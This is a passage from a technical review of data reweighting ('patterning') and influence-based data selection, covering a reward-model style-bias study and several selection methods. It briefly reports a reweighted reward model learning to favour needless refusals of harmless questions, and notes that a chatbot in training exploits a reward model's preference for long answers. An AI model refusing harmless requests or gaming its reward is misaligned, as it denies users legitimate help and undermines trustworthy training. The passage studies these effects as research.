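The bracket experiment is the more impressive of the two. Wang and Murfet changed how models behaved on a kind of input that never appeared in training, using only examples on which both rules agree. The two datasets also partly control for each other, because any general effect of duplicating examples would probably have changed both sets of models in the same way.

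However, although Wang and Murfet could reliably stop models from learning the correct rule, they were much less successful at promoting it. When they tried, average accuracy on the omitted sequences reached only about a half. A developer who trained a single model on Almost Equal would still have a substantial chance of getting one that only counts brackets.

The experiments also included no comparison with simpler ways of choosing examples. One such way is to pick the sequences on which Nested models are least confident relative to Equal-Count models, which takes a single forward pass per example and no sampling. Someone who knew the two rules might even guess that sequences with a fault at the very end would be hard for a model that checks nesting. Without such comparisons, it is unclear how much the susceptibilities contributed.

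The method also started from trained models that had learned each rule, and Wang and Murfet used the omitted sequences to tell them apart. Anyone who has those sequences and their correct answers could add them to the training data, where they would contradict Equal-Count. Patterning would be more valuable when developers can recognise a model that generalises badly but can't write training examples that rule out its behaviour. They would still need at least one model that generalises well to measure against, and obtaining one may be the hardest part for a large model.

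## Did reweighting improve a 9-billion-parameter reward model?

Reweighting made the reward model depend less on style, but did not make it better overall at telling good answers from bad ones. The September 2026 study by Wang and colleagues is the first to use patterning on a problem that developers of large models face.

### How a reward model comes to prefer long answers

A reward model learns to score answers from pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. If r₊ is its score for the better answer and r₋ its score for the other, the loss on the pair is

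loss = −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability that the first answer is better. The loss is 0.13 if the better answer scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The model can lower this loss by scoring answers on any feature that better answers tend to share, even if that feature isn't what makes them better.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about quantum superposition, at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the explanation wrong, but the score only fell to 4.47. Adding a final clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

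Their benchmark, RM-Bench, measures this bias with 1,327 questions in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each question has a right answer and a wrong one, and each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons, which form three splits:

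- **Easy:** the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

A model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three, while one that looked only at style would get every Easy comparison right, get every Hard one wrong, and have to guess on Normal. In 2024, one of the leading reward models scored 46.6% when style favored the worse response, below the 50% expected from guessing.

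### The experiment

Wang and colleagues started with Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open language model from Google, and Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public collection of 77,012 preference pairs. They dropped 2,504 pairs whose two answers became identical when cut to length, leaving 74,508.

They first trained an ordinary reward model with one pass through the data. Then they drew 400 samples from the local posterior around it and estimated how changing each pair's weight would affect the model's losses on RM-Bench. With so few draws, a correlation near zero has a standard error of at least 0.05, so many of the individual estimates must be noisy. They inverted the susceptibility matrix to get one weight per pair, then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data. They repeated both the ordinary and the reweighted training with five random seeds.

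One of the two main patterning targets, the three-loss target, has one observable for each split. The goal was to change the Easy, Normal and Hard losses in the proportions +2, −1 and −2.

The fifteen-loss target has an Easy, a Normal and a Hard loss for each of five domains: chat, code, mathematics, harmful requests that a chatbot should refuse, and harmless questions that sound alarming. In each domain, Wang and colleagues aimed to raise the Easy loss, lower the Hard loss by the same amount and leave the Normal loss unchanged.

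### What changed

The table gives average accuracy over the five seeds, in per cent, with the change from ordinary training in brackets.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-loss target | 73.6 (−14.0) | 69.1 (−1.5) | 56.6 (+14.2) | 66.4 (−0.4) | 76.0 (−1.4) |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 (−5.6) | 71.2 (+0.6) | 52.6 (+10.2) | 68.6 (+1.7) | 73.1 (−4.3) |

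The gains on Hard are large compared with their standard errors of 1.2 points. Normal is the best measure of how well the model judges content, because style neither helps nor hurts there. The score on Normal barely changed, falling by 1.5 points with the three-loss target (standard error 0.4) and rising by 0.6 with the fifteen-loss target (standard error 0.5).

*RewardBench 2* provides a check from outside RM-Bench. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built it from new questions collected from people, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. They report that its scores correlate highly with how well reward models work in later use. The fifteen-loss target lowered this score by more than eight standard errors. This drop matters more than the 1.7-point gain on RM-Bench, because the target also came from RM-Bench.

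A weaker setting had the smallest side effects. With target proportions of +4, −1 and −2 and less than half the strength, Hard rose by 9.2 points and Easy fell by 6.8. Overall accuracy changed by +0.5 and RewardBench 2 by −0.2, both within about one standard error of zero. A developer who mainly wanted less style bias might well prefer this setting.

The fifteen-loss results differ a lot between domains. In the next table, "strength" is how far Wang and colleagues aimed to move the Easy and Hard losses relative to the other domains, and the remaining columns give changes in accuracy.

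| Domain | Strength | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.5 | −2.0 | +4.5 | +12.1 |
| Code | 2.0 | −2.1 | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Mathematics | 1.0 | −17.2 | −1.8 | +22.7 |
| Harmful requests | 1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Harmless but alarming | 1.0 | −1.7 | +1.0 | +9.8 |

About 70% of the gain came from chat, which has only 129 questions but counts for a quarter of the overall score. Chat is also the only domain where Normal accuracy clearly rose, so the reweighted model may have become better at spotting factual errors in conversation.

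Scores on code hardly changed, although Wang and colleagues had reweighted most strongly to improve them. The ordinary model scored 52.2% on code when styles matched, which is close to chance, 73.0% on Easy and 29.1% on Hard, so it was judging code largely by its presentation. Reweighting didn't teach it to recognise working code and did little to stop it from judging by style. Perhaps the 74,508 pairs contain too little information about whether code is correct for any choice of weights to help.

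The three-loss target had its largest effect on chat. Easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5% and Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, which closed the gap between them. But both were well below the 74.3% on Normal. A model that ignored style should have scored about the same on all three, so style probably still affected individual scores, sometimes in favour of the longer answer and sometimes against it.

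### A collapse on harmless questions

The three-loss target sharply reduced accuracy in one domain. RM-Bench includes 157 questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the reward model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy version, which pairs a more elaborate helpful answer with a plainer refusal, and from 92.2% to 75.4% on the Normal version.

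Wang and colleagues suspected that training pairs of the same kind were responsible. They searched the data for stock refusal phrases and found 3,466 pairs in which only the worse answer was a refusal. The average weight of these pairs was 0.51, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. In 2,112 of them, the better answer was more than twice as long as the refusal, and these had an average weight of 0.27.

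More than a quarter of the 2,112 pairs had negative weights. Wang and colleagues handled a negative weight by swapping the pair's labels, so the reweighted training taught the model to prefer a needless refusal in nearly 600 cases. Length explains about 60% of the pairs' low average weight, because other pairs whose better answer was much longer also lost weight, though less. Almost all of the pairs came from a single source, WildGuard's harmless requests with suspicious framing.

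To test the diagnosis, they reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and retrained with all the other weights unchanged. The drop on the Easy version of the harmless questions shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and on the Normal version from 16.8 to 4.5. Hard accuracy across RM-Bench was 14.6 points above ordinary training, slightly more than before, and the loss on RewardBench 2 was still 1.4 points. Averaging the three splits gives an overall gain of about 1.3 points. The repaired version did better than the original three-loss target on almost every measure.

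With data weights, people can read the examples behind a side effect and change them, and this experiment demonstrates that practical advantage well. Less than 3% of the dataset accounted for about 70% of the damage. The experiment would have been stronger with a control that reset a different 2,112 pairs, such as pairs without refusals whose better answers were just as long. Wang and colleagues also knew to look at refusals because of what the damaged questions had in common. A side effect that no benchmark measured would have been much harder to find.

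The fifteen-loss target has a separate loss for the harmless questions, and with it, accuracy on the Easy version of those questions fell by only 1.7 points. But the score on RewardBench 2 fell three times as much as it did with the repaired three-loss target.

One possible reason for that loss is that the fifteen-loss target lowered the weight of Magpie Ultra, a source that supplies 30% of the pairs. Its better answers come from a model trained to follow instructions, while its worse ones come from a raw language model and are often broken text. Extra weight on these pairs would have lowered most of the benchmark losses, but it would have helped more on Easy questions than on Normal or Hard ones, and the target penalised that difference. Giving useful examples less weight for this reason could easily harm a model on other tests, although Wang and colleagues did not check whether it caused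 the loss here.

Reweighting with susceptibilities gave OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter style bias, more weight than average, even though the method used no information about where each pair came from.

### Would a simple length rule have worked?

Answer length explains little of the variation in the weights, so a developer couldn't reproduce them just by counting words. Wang and colleagues found that a pair's weight in the three-loss version tended to fall as the better answer got longer relative to the worse one, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The correlations with headings, bullet points and numbered lists nearly disappeared among pairs of similar length. With the fifteen-loss target, the correlation with length almost disappeared too.

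They also retrained a model with weights that depended only on length. These results come from single runs, so they differ a little from the five-seed averages above.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Three-loss target | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length rule greatly overcorrected. The resulting model did better when the right answer was shorter or plainer, and it scored 9.4 points lower on RewardBench 2.

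But the length rule was also about 19 times as steep as patterning. It lowered the weight by about 2.5 for each standard deviation by which the better answer was longer, while the straight line that best fits patterning's weights falls by 0.13. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a gentler rule might give a better balance. They tried many targets and strengths for patterning but only one setting for the length rule.

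We can roughly estimate the effects of a gentler length rule by scaling down all of the original rule's effects until its gain on Hard matches patterning's 12.2 points. It would then lose about 17 points on Easy, compared with patterning's 13.6, and about 3.8 on RewardBench 2, compared with 1.5. Patterning would still do better, but side effects may not shrink in proportion to the gain, so only testing a properly tuned length rule could show which method is better.

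### Comparison with editing the model directly

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced the same bias without retraining. They generated 500 answers in two versions, with and without Markdown, and ran them through a reward model. They used existing sparse autoencoders to look for internal features that responded strongly and consistently to the formatting. They then set the top ten to zero whenever the model scored an answer.

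SteerRM raised Hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, with gains ranging from 3.4 to 10.3. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. Wang and colleagues compare their 14.2-point gain from patterning with the 10.3-point gain, and also with a 13.2-point gain that SteerRM achieved when Sun and colleagues took the paired answers from RM-Bench itself. Wang and colleagues consider the second comparison fairer because patterning also used RM-Bench, and they describe 13.2 points as SteerRM's strongest gain on Hard.

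SteerRM has done better than that, however. When Sun and colleagues found the features in one reward model and removed them from others, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points in URM and by 28.4 in Tulu. Overall accuracy fell by 6.5 points in Tulu but rose by 0.6 in URM. In the test with paired answers from RM-Bench, overall accuracy rose by 2.0 points. SteerRM can therefore match patterning's gain on Hard without lowering overall accuracy, and it needs no new training run.

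These comparisons are loose because the two methods were applied to different reward models, and there are no RewardBench 2 scores for SteerRM to show its side effects. SteerRM needs existing sparse autoencoders for the base model, and the developer must be able to write pairs of answers that differ only in the unwanted feature. Such pairs are easy to write for Markdown, and Sun and colleagues also managed to write them for polite phrases. Patterning only needs a benchmark on which the bias shows up, so it might work for biases that are harder to isolate.

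Sun and colleagues also show that a gain on Hard alone is not enough to show improvement. They tried a cruder edit, which subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the model's internal activity. In one model this reversed the bias, so that the model favored plain answers over formatted ones. Hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, but Easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8%, and the overall score was close to chance.

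### Do the weights work for other models?

Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours, so it matters whether other models can use the same data weights. Wang and colleagues retrained three more models using the weights they had computed for Gemma 2 9B, again with five seeds each. The table shows changes relative to ordinary training of the same model.

| Retrained model | Target | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
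|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Three losses | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fifteen losses | +8.3 | −1.0 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Three losses | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Fifteen losses | +6.7 | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three losses | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fifteen losses | +1.9 | −1.4 | −4.8 |

The three-loss weights worked about as well on other Gemma models as on the original. For the 2-billion-parameter version, the gain on Hard was nearly three times the 5.7 points that SteerRM achieved on another reward model with the same base. The result for the 27-billion-parameter version is more useful because it means a developer could measure susceptibilities on a small model and apply the weights to one three times as large, though nobody has tested a bigger difference in size.

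The weights did little to improve Llama on Hard, where both gains were within two standard errors of zero, while SteerRM improved a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B by 9.2 points. The fifteen-loss weights also lowered Llama's RewardBench 2 score by 4.8 points, so their side effect transferred to Llama much more than their benefit did.

Wang and colleagues take the success within the Gemma family as a sign that the weights capture something about the data, not just one model. The Llama result limits this interpretation, because weights that mainly described the data should have worked there too. Wang and colleagues suggest that transfer may require a similar architecture and training setup. Llama's learning rate was also five times that of Gemma 2 9B, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

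### How independent is the evidence?

The study used losses on 1,327 RM-Bench questions to set the weights, then measured the result by accuracy on the same questions. The model never trained on those questions, and they affected the weights only through three or fifteen average losses, so there was less room for overfitting than if the weights had been fitted to each question separately. But the gain could be smaller on new questions of the same kind. A simple check would have been to set the weights with half of RM-Bench and test on the other half.

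Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to RewardBench 2 as their main independent check, since its questions weren't used to compute the susceptibilities. But they looked at RewardBench 2 scores when they chose the target and its strength, so they describe it as a validation set rather than a held-out test. Choosing settings partly because they did little harm on RewardBench 2 tends to understate the harm. The five-seed averages are reassuring because the losses were about the same as in the single runs, but repeating the training doesn't replace testing on a benchmark that wasn't used to choose the settings.

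### How much did the theory contribute?

Both interventions were far too strong for the first-order theory to be reliable. The fifteen-loss intervention was stronger, with αβ at about 1.4. It gave 18.1% of the pairs negative weights, so the model trained on about 13,500 pairs with swapped labels.

The linear prediction broke down in some of the results. The three-loss target should have lowered the loss on Normal questions, but accuracy on them fell. The fifteen-loss target should have lowered the Hard loss twice as much in code as in mathematics, yet Hard accuracy rose about ten times as much in mathematics as in code. Accuracy and loss can move differently, so this isn't a direct test, but it suggests that the theory predicted the size of each effect poorly. It predicted direction better, since with the fifteen-loss target Easy accuracy fell and Hard accuracy rose in all five domains, as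 intended.

Wang and colleagues reasonably argue in their defence that the theory only has to supply a direction, but this makes the comparison with simpler methods more important. If a developer finds the right target and strength by trial and error, a less principled direction might do just as well after the same amount of tuning. The obvious methods to compare are classical influence functions and gradient similarity, which both predicted the results of retraining better than the Bayesian influence function in Kreer and colleagues' language experiment. Wang and colleagues did not retrain with weights from either method.

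They also acknowledge that they have little theoretical control over the SGLD sampling. The estimates were good enough to reduce a strong, simple bias in the experiment, but doing so may not require much precision.

### Was this a capability gain?

None of the reweighted models showed a capability gain by the definition used here. The three-loss version did slightly worse on Normal questions, on RM-Bench overall and on RewardBench 2. The fifteen-loss version and the repaired three-loss version did better on RM-Bench overall but worse on RewardBench 2. The gentler version had no net gain or loss. All of them also required extra computation to calculate the susceptibilities.

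Wang and colleagues deliberately aimed for a higher loss on Easy questions, so the study wasn't designed to produce a capability gain and doesn't show what would happen if someone tried to lower every loss at once. A less biased reward model could be more useful than expected from its average accuracy, because a chatbot in training will exploit a reward model's consistent preference for long answers. Testing this would require training chatbots with the ordinary and reweighted models and comparing them, which Wang and colleagues have not done.

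Ordinary data curation has improved reward models much more than reweighting has. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources. Fewer than 20 annotators verified a small part of them over about nine months, using search engines and language models. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar human-checked examples, and two reward models trained on the results helped sort the rest. This left 26 million pairs, about 350 times as many as Wang and colleagues used.

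A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on these pairs scored 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues added discarded pairs with their labels reversed, the model scored 93.5% on Hard and 86.5% on RewardBench 2. They had removed training pairs that shared long runs of words with the benchmarks' questions, so simple leakage is unlikely to explain the scores.

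Differences in the base model don't explain the gap with patterning either. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 9B, the model that Wang and colleagues used, on their curated data. The resulting model scored 86.1% on RM-Bench overall, against 68.6% for the best of Wang and colleagues' main results. The difference was smaller on RewardBench 2, where it scored 78.1%, against 77.4% for Wang and colleagues' ordinary model and 73.1% for their fifteen-loss version.

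More data alone did not produce these gains. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The curated set was only about four times the size of Wang and colleagues' set.

The gains also carried over to chatbots. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot with several reward models. It averaged 40.9 on four tests of chat ability with their best reward model, and 34.4 with an earlier one more than three times the size.

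Both projects reversed the labels on many pairs, but for different reasons. Liu, Zeng and colleagues reversed a label when the evidence suggested it was wrong, and people who checked a sample agreed with 92% of the reversals. Patterning reverses a label whenever doing so should move the benchmark losses towards the target, even if the label is right, as it was for many of the needless refusals. This may partly explain why curation improved accuracy on all three splits, while patterning mostly improved some at the expense of others.

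Wang and colleagues see patterning as an addition to curation, not a replacement for it. The 74,508 pairs they reweighted come from the same collection that Liu, Zeng and colleagues started with to build their curated set of 26 million pairs, so the natural next experiment would be to reweight that set. Patterning would have much less style bias to remove there, because the best model trained on the curated set has a gap of only about 10 points between Easy and Hard.

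## How is training data already selected to make models more capable?

Developers already choose training data to make language models more capable, and some methods have halved the compute needed to reach a given score. To be useful for this purpose, susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions (BIFs) would have to outperform those methods after counting the compute needed to measure them. The strongest existing methods are mostly simple, and several don't estimate influence.

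### Setting the mix of sources

A pretraining dataset usually combines several domains, such as Wikipedia, books and computer code. Developers used to set the proportions by intuition or by training many models on different mixes. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, automated the choice in three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a starting mix.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, and adjust the mix as it learns. At each step, the algorithm measures how far the proxy's loss on each domain exceeds the reference model's. This excess loss λ shows how much the proxy still has to learn there.
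3. Average the domain weights over the proxy's training and use them to train a large model.

In the second step, each domain's weight α grows with its excess loss:

new α ∝ old α × exp(λ)

If two domains start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.4 and 0.1, their weights become 0.57 and 0.43.

Xie and colleagues used two 280-million-parameter models to choose the proportions of the Pile's 22 domains for training an 8-billion-parameter model. The large model's average accuracy on five tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the Pile's default proportions, and it reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the small models took 8% as much compute as the full large run, so matching the default model took a little under half that run's compute in total. The result counts as a capability gain under this report's definition.

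The baseline was weak, though, because the Pile's creators had set its proportions by hand. On GLaM, a dataset with eight domains, one round of DoReMi did about as well as equal weights. A second round matched the performance of weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. DoReMi's weights also depended on the proxy model. The 280-million-parameter proxy raised the share of one collection of web pages from 11% to 61%, while a 1-billion-parameter proxy favoured a different collection.

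DoReMi lowered the loss on all 22 domains, including those whose weight it reduced. This was possible because training of large language models usually stops well before the loss reaches a minimum. Xie and colleagues suggest that models need few examples to learn either very predictable or very random text, which frees up weight for domains that help with the others. Gains in pretraining may therefore come mostly from faster learning, which scores from a finished model may not capture.

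### Matching gradients

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, scored individual examples for instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a language model to follow requests. Their method starts from the effect of a single training step. With learning rate η, a step on example z moves the model weights by −η∇ℓ_z, so the loss on a target question q changes by about

−η ∇ℓ_q · ∇ℓ_z

An example helps if its gradient points the same way as the target's. This is gradient similarity, with no correction for curvature.

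LESS trains a small set of add-on weights on a random 5% of the data, saving four checkpoints. It computes each candidate's gradient at every checkpoint, adjusts it for the optimiser and compresses it to 8,192 numbers. It then adds up the candidate's cosine similarities to the target's gradients and keeps the 5% of candidates with the highest totals. Short answers tend to have large gradients and would otherwise dominate the selection, but cosine similarity ignores a gradient's size.

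Xia and colleagues selected from about 270,000 examples. The table shows accuracy for Llama 2 7B on exam questions (MMLU), questions in nine languages (TyDi QA) and difficult reasoning tasks (BBH).

| Test | Random 5% | LESS 5% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TyDi QA | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

Training on data selected by LESS beat training on all the data in five of nine comparisons across three base models. LESS selected a separate dataset for each test, so these results show that it can produce models specialized for particular tests, but not that it can produce a better general model.

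Data that LESS selected using Llama 2 7B also improved Mistral 7B, a model from a different family. By contrast, patterning weights measured on Gemma did little to reduce a Llama reward model's style bias, though the tasks were too different to compare the two results directly.

### Predicting influence during pretraining

LESS chooses its data once, but Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, selected new data every 10,000 steps of pretraining. Each time, they tried a single training step on each text in a sample and recorded how much the step lowered the loss on a reference task. They trained a small model to predict these results from the text, then used it to score the whole corpus. The next stage of training used a fifth of the corpus, sampled to favour high scores.

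This method resembles the online version of patterning that Wang and Murfet proposed, but it measures influence by direct trial, without sampling a posterior. The table gives average accuracy on nine tasks for models with 410 million parameters. The compute figures include the compute used for selection.

| Method | Compute (10¹⁹ operations) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 6.35 | 44.5 |
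| Removing texts with similar meanings | 7.81 | 45.2 |
| LESS | 246.35 | 44.6 |
| MATES | 8.11 | 45.8 |

LESS used 39 times as much compute as random selection for almost no gain. MATES gained 1.3 points with the smaller model and 1.1 points with the 1-billion-parameter model. If the tasks are independent, the smaller model's gain is about two standard errors, so it is probably real. Yu and colleagues report that MATES reached some accuracy levels with less than half the compute of random selection. But removing similar texts, which requires no influence estimates, achieved more than half of MATES's gain at both sizes.

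A one-step trial can miss effects that build up over a whole run. *BLISS* (2025) criticizes MATES for this and trains its scoring model to account for how selection changes later learning. Among later methods for choosing data during pretraining, *OPUS* (2026) selects data at every iteration, and *DAiSy* (2026) keeps updating its estimates of how useful the data are.

### Classical influence on larger models

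Classical influence functions have also become much faster to compute. The LoGra algorithm, introduced in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), compresses each example's gradient without first computing it in full. In most layers, the gradient is a sum of products of two smaller vectors, the layer's input and an error signal from the layers above. LoGra compresses both vectors before multiplying them. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this can shrink the matrices used for compression from 128 terabytes to 1 gigabyte.

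In a test with Llama 3 8B Instruct and a billion tokens of data, LoGra processed up to 6,500 times as much data per second as EK-FAC. In smaller tests, its accuracy was competitive with that of methods that need more compute. The BIF was also much faster than EK-FAC, but its test differed too much from LoGra's to show whether it is faster than LoGra.

Choe and colleagues wanted to credit the people who supply data, and did not test LoGra as a way of choosing training data. Computing gradients for a whole training set still takes about as much compute as one epoch of training. *ZOIF* (2026) uses only forward passes to estimate influence for data selection. It scores examples at a pretrained checkpoint without first training the model to a minimum, so scoring examples away from a minimum doesn't require Bayesian sampling.

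### Do influence methods beat simpler ones?

Influence methods often do worse than other methods once the compute spent on selection is counted. Yin and Rush (*Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, 2024) found that many powerful selection methods were almost never the best use of a fixed compute budget for fine-tuning. Gradient-based selection was worthwhile only if the model being trained was about ten times the size of the model that scored the data.

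In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such methods still work on large pools of data. They chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from one of 5.8 million. The table shows average scores for Llama 2 7B.

| Method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
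| Examples of middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

RDS+ compares the model's internal activity on a candidate example with its activity on the target examples, without using gradients. It performed best on both pools, and its lead over random selection was greater on the larger pool. LESS required too much compute to run on the larger pool. Four of the seven methods that Ivison and colleagues examined did worse when selecting from more data.

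In the original LESS experiments, a similar comparison of internal activity did worse than random selection. That version used only the last token of each text, while RDS+ takes a weighted average over all the tokens. This small change to a simple method reversed the ranking, so we can learn little about the value of influence estimates by comparing them with a poorly tuned baseline.

RDS+ also worked for several tasks at once, selecting 326,000 examples that produced a better model than a mixture chosen by people. When choosing hundreds of thousands of examples or more, it beat random selection by about two points on average while using less compute. The best method in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) selected 3.5 to 5% of a pool of 2 million examples and scored about 1.4 points higher than RDS+ and 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than training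 on the whole pool.

For pretraining, the most thorough comparison is *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which involved more than 500 models. Its method, BETR, ranks 10 million web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. It then trains a simple text classifier to recognise high-ranking documents and keeps the top tenth of the full corpus. BETR uses questions only from the benchmarks' training sets, and removing documents that overlapped with the test questions barely changed the results.

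BETR matched a strong quality classifier with 1.8 to 2.5 times less compute, and unfiltered data with 4.7 times less. The classifier had beaten several more elaborate methods in earlier work. However, part of BETR's gain came from specialising in its target benchmarks. With 7-billion-parameter models, BETR raised the average on its ten target benchmarks from 64.8 to 66.5, but on 39 others it scored 44.2, compared with the classifier's 46.3.

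The researchers also swapped the two sets of benchmarks, choosing data to match the 39 and testing on the original ten. The average was then 65.0, only 0.2 points above the classifier's, and on a second corpus the lead was 0.7 points. These smaller gains are the better measure of general capability, because the data wasn't chosen to match the test benchmarks. Patterning would also use benchmark losses as its targets, so its gains could likewise be smaller on benchmarks it didn't target.

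### Reinforcement learning

Influence estimates have done better in reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) scored about 47,000 mathematics problems by how closely their gradients matched that of a small validation set. To save time, they calculated the gradients from answers collected before training instead of generating new ones. They rescored the problems at the start of each phase and trained on the top tenth.

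A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on selected problems, reached a given accuracy on the targeted tests in 2.66 times fewer steps than one trained on all the problems. Including the time spent on selection, it was 2.17 times faster. After 1,000 steps, it averaged 70.3% on those tests, compared with 69.4% for the model trained on all the problems and 68.7% for one whose problems were selected using influence scores calculated only once. On tests the selection had not targeted, it scored 29.6%, compared with 27.1% for the model trained on all the problems.

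The validation problems came from the test sets, which weakens the result on the targeted tests. The results on the untargeted tests don't have this weakness, and choosing problems at random in each phase did clearly worse. These results are probably the best evidence so far that influence-based selection can produce a capability gain. But the method uses gradient similarity, with no Hessian or posterior.

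Influence is also harder to define in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training data. Changing one example alters the model, which then produces different answers to learn from. *RL-IF* (2026) tries to estimate these later effects, which most attribution methods miss because they assume a fixed data distribution. The BIF, as Kreer and colleagues define it, also assumes a fixed distribution.

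### Removing harmful examples

A developer can also use influence scores to find training data that makes a model worse. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, did this for a small reward model that compared summaries. They scored about 8,500 preference pairs by their influence on the loss for 100 validation pairs and dropped the most harmful tenth. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points, but the gain wasn't statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs.

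In the same study, gradient similarity was about as good as chance at finding harmful pairs, but it was better than classical influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity rated most helpful lowered the model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions rated most helpful left it at about 56%. Curvature may therefore matter more for finding bad data than for finding good data. If so, a method that captures the shape of the loss well, as the BIF aims to, might be more useful for cleaning a dataset than for choosing its best examples.

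The validation set determines what any of these scores measure. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) suggests using comparisons made by experts, so that the scores would show which training pairs agree with the experts' judgement.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, used as its target a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as malice. The researchers used the classical influence formula to estimate how each training example would affect activity along that direction. They also tried a much faster filter, which only measures how strongly an example already activates the direction. On 1,000 examples, the filter took 57 seconds and the influence calculation took about 1,170 seconds, not counting the time needed to approximate the inverse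 Hessian.

They tested these methods on a public collection of conversations, a small share of which were toxic. Training Qwen2 7B on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its score for malice from about 0.5 to 2.3. When trained on only the 5% of conversations that the low-compute filter rated safest, the model still scored 67 on instructions, and its malice score was 0.8. No other method did better overall. However, the filter ranked conversations by safety, so the instruction score probably stayed at 67 because this kind of training needs few examples, not because the filter found especially useful ones.

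The low-compute filter was less reliable when the training data didn't resemble the behaviour in question. In one test, training on mistakes in school mathematics made a model more malicious, and the filter sometimes failed completely to find the examples responsible. Influence methods did better in that test.

*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that filtering fine-tuning data to change a model's broad behaviours often worked less well than removing data at random. The filtering methods included a classifier on the model's internal activity and a language model that read every document.

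### What could the new tools add?

No public study, from Timaeus, Resolution or anyone else, has used the BIF or susceptibilities to improve a model's general performance. Other researchers do use the BIF for analysis; *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, for example, uses it at several points in training to check whether a rewritten answer is more closely linked to a target behaviour than the original.

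The table compares the main methods with the BIF and patterning.

| Method | Target | What it scores | How it handles several targets | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | Excess loss on each domain | Domains | Adds weight where the model lags most | Two small models |
| LESS | Loss on a few chosen examples | Examples | Takes the best score on any target | Short training run and gradients |
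| MATES | Loss on a reference task | Examples | Combines them into one loss | Trial steps and a small predictor |
| LoGra | Loss on a query | Examples | Scores each separately | Compressed gradients and curvature |
| RDS+ | Similarity to chosen examples | Examples | Picks for each target in turn | Internal activity |
| BETR | Similarity to benchmark questions | Documents | Takes the best rank for any question | A text-embedding model and a classifier |
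| BIF | Any observable, usually a loss | Examples or tokens | Scores each separately | Posterior samples around a checkpoint |
| Patterning | Chosen changes in several observables | Examples or tokens | Solves for all of them together | The same samples and a small matrix inverse |

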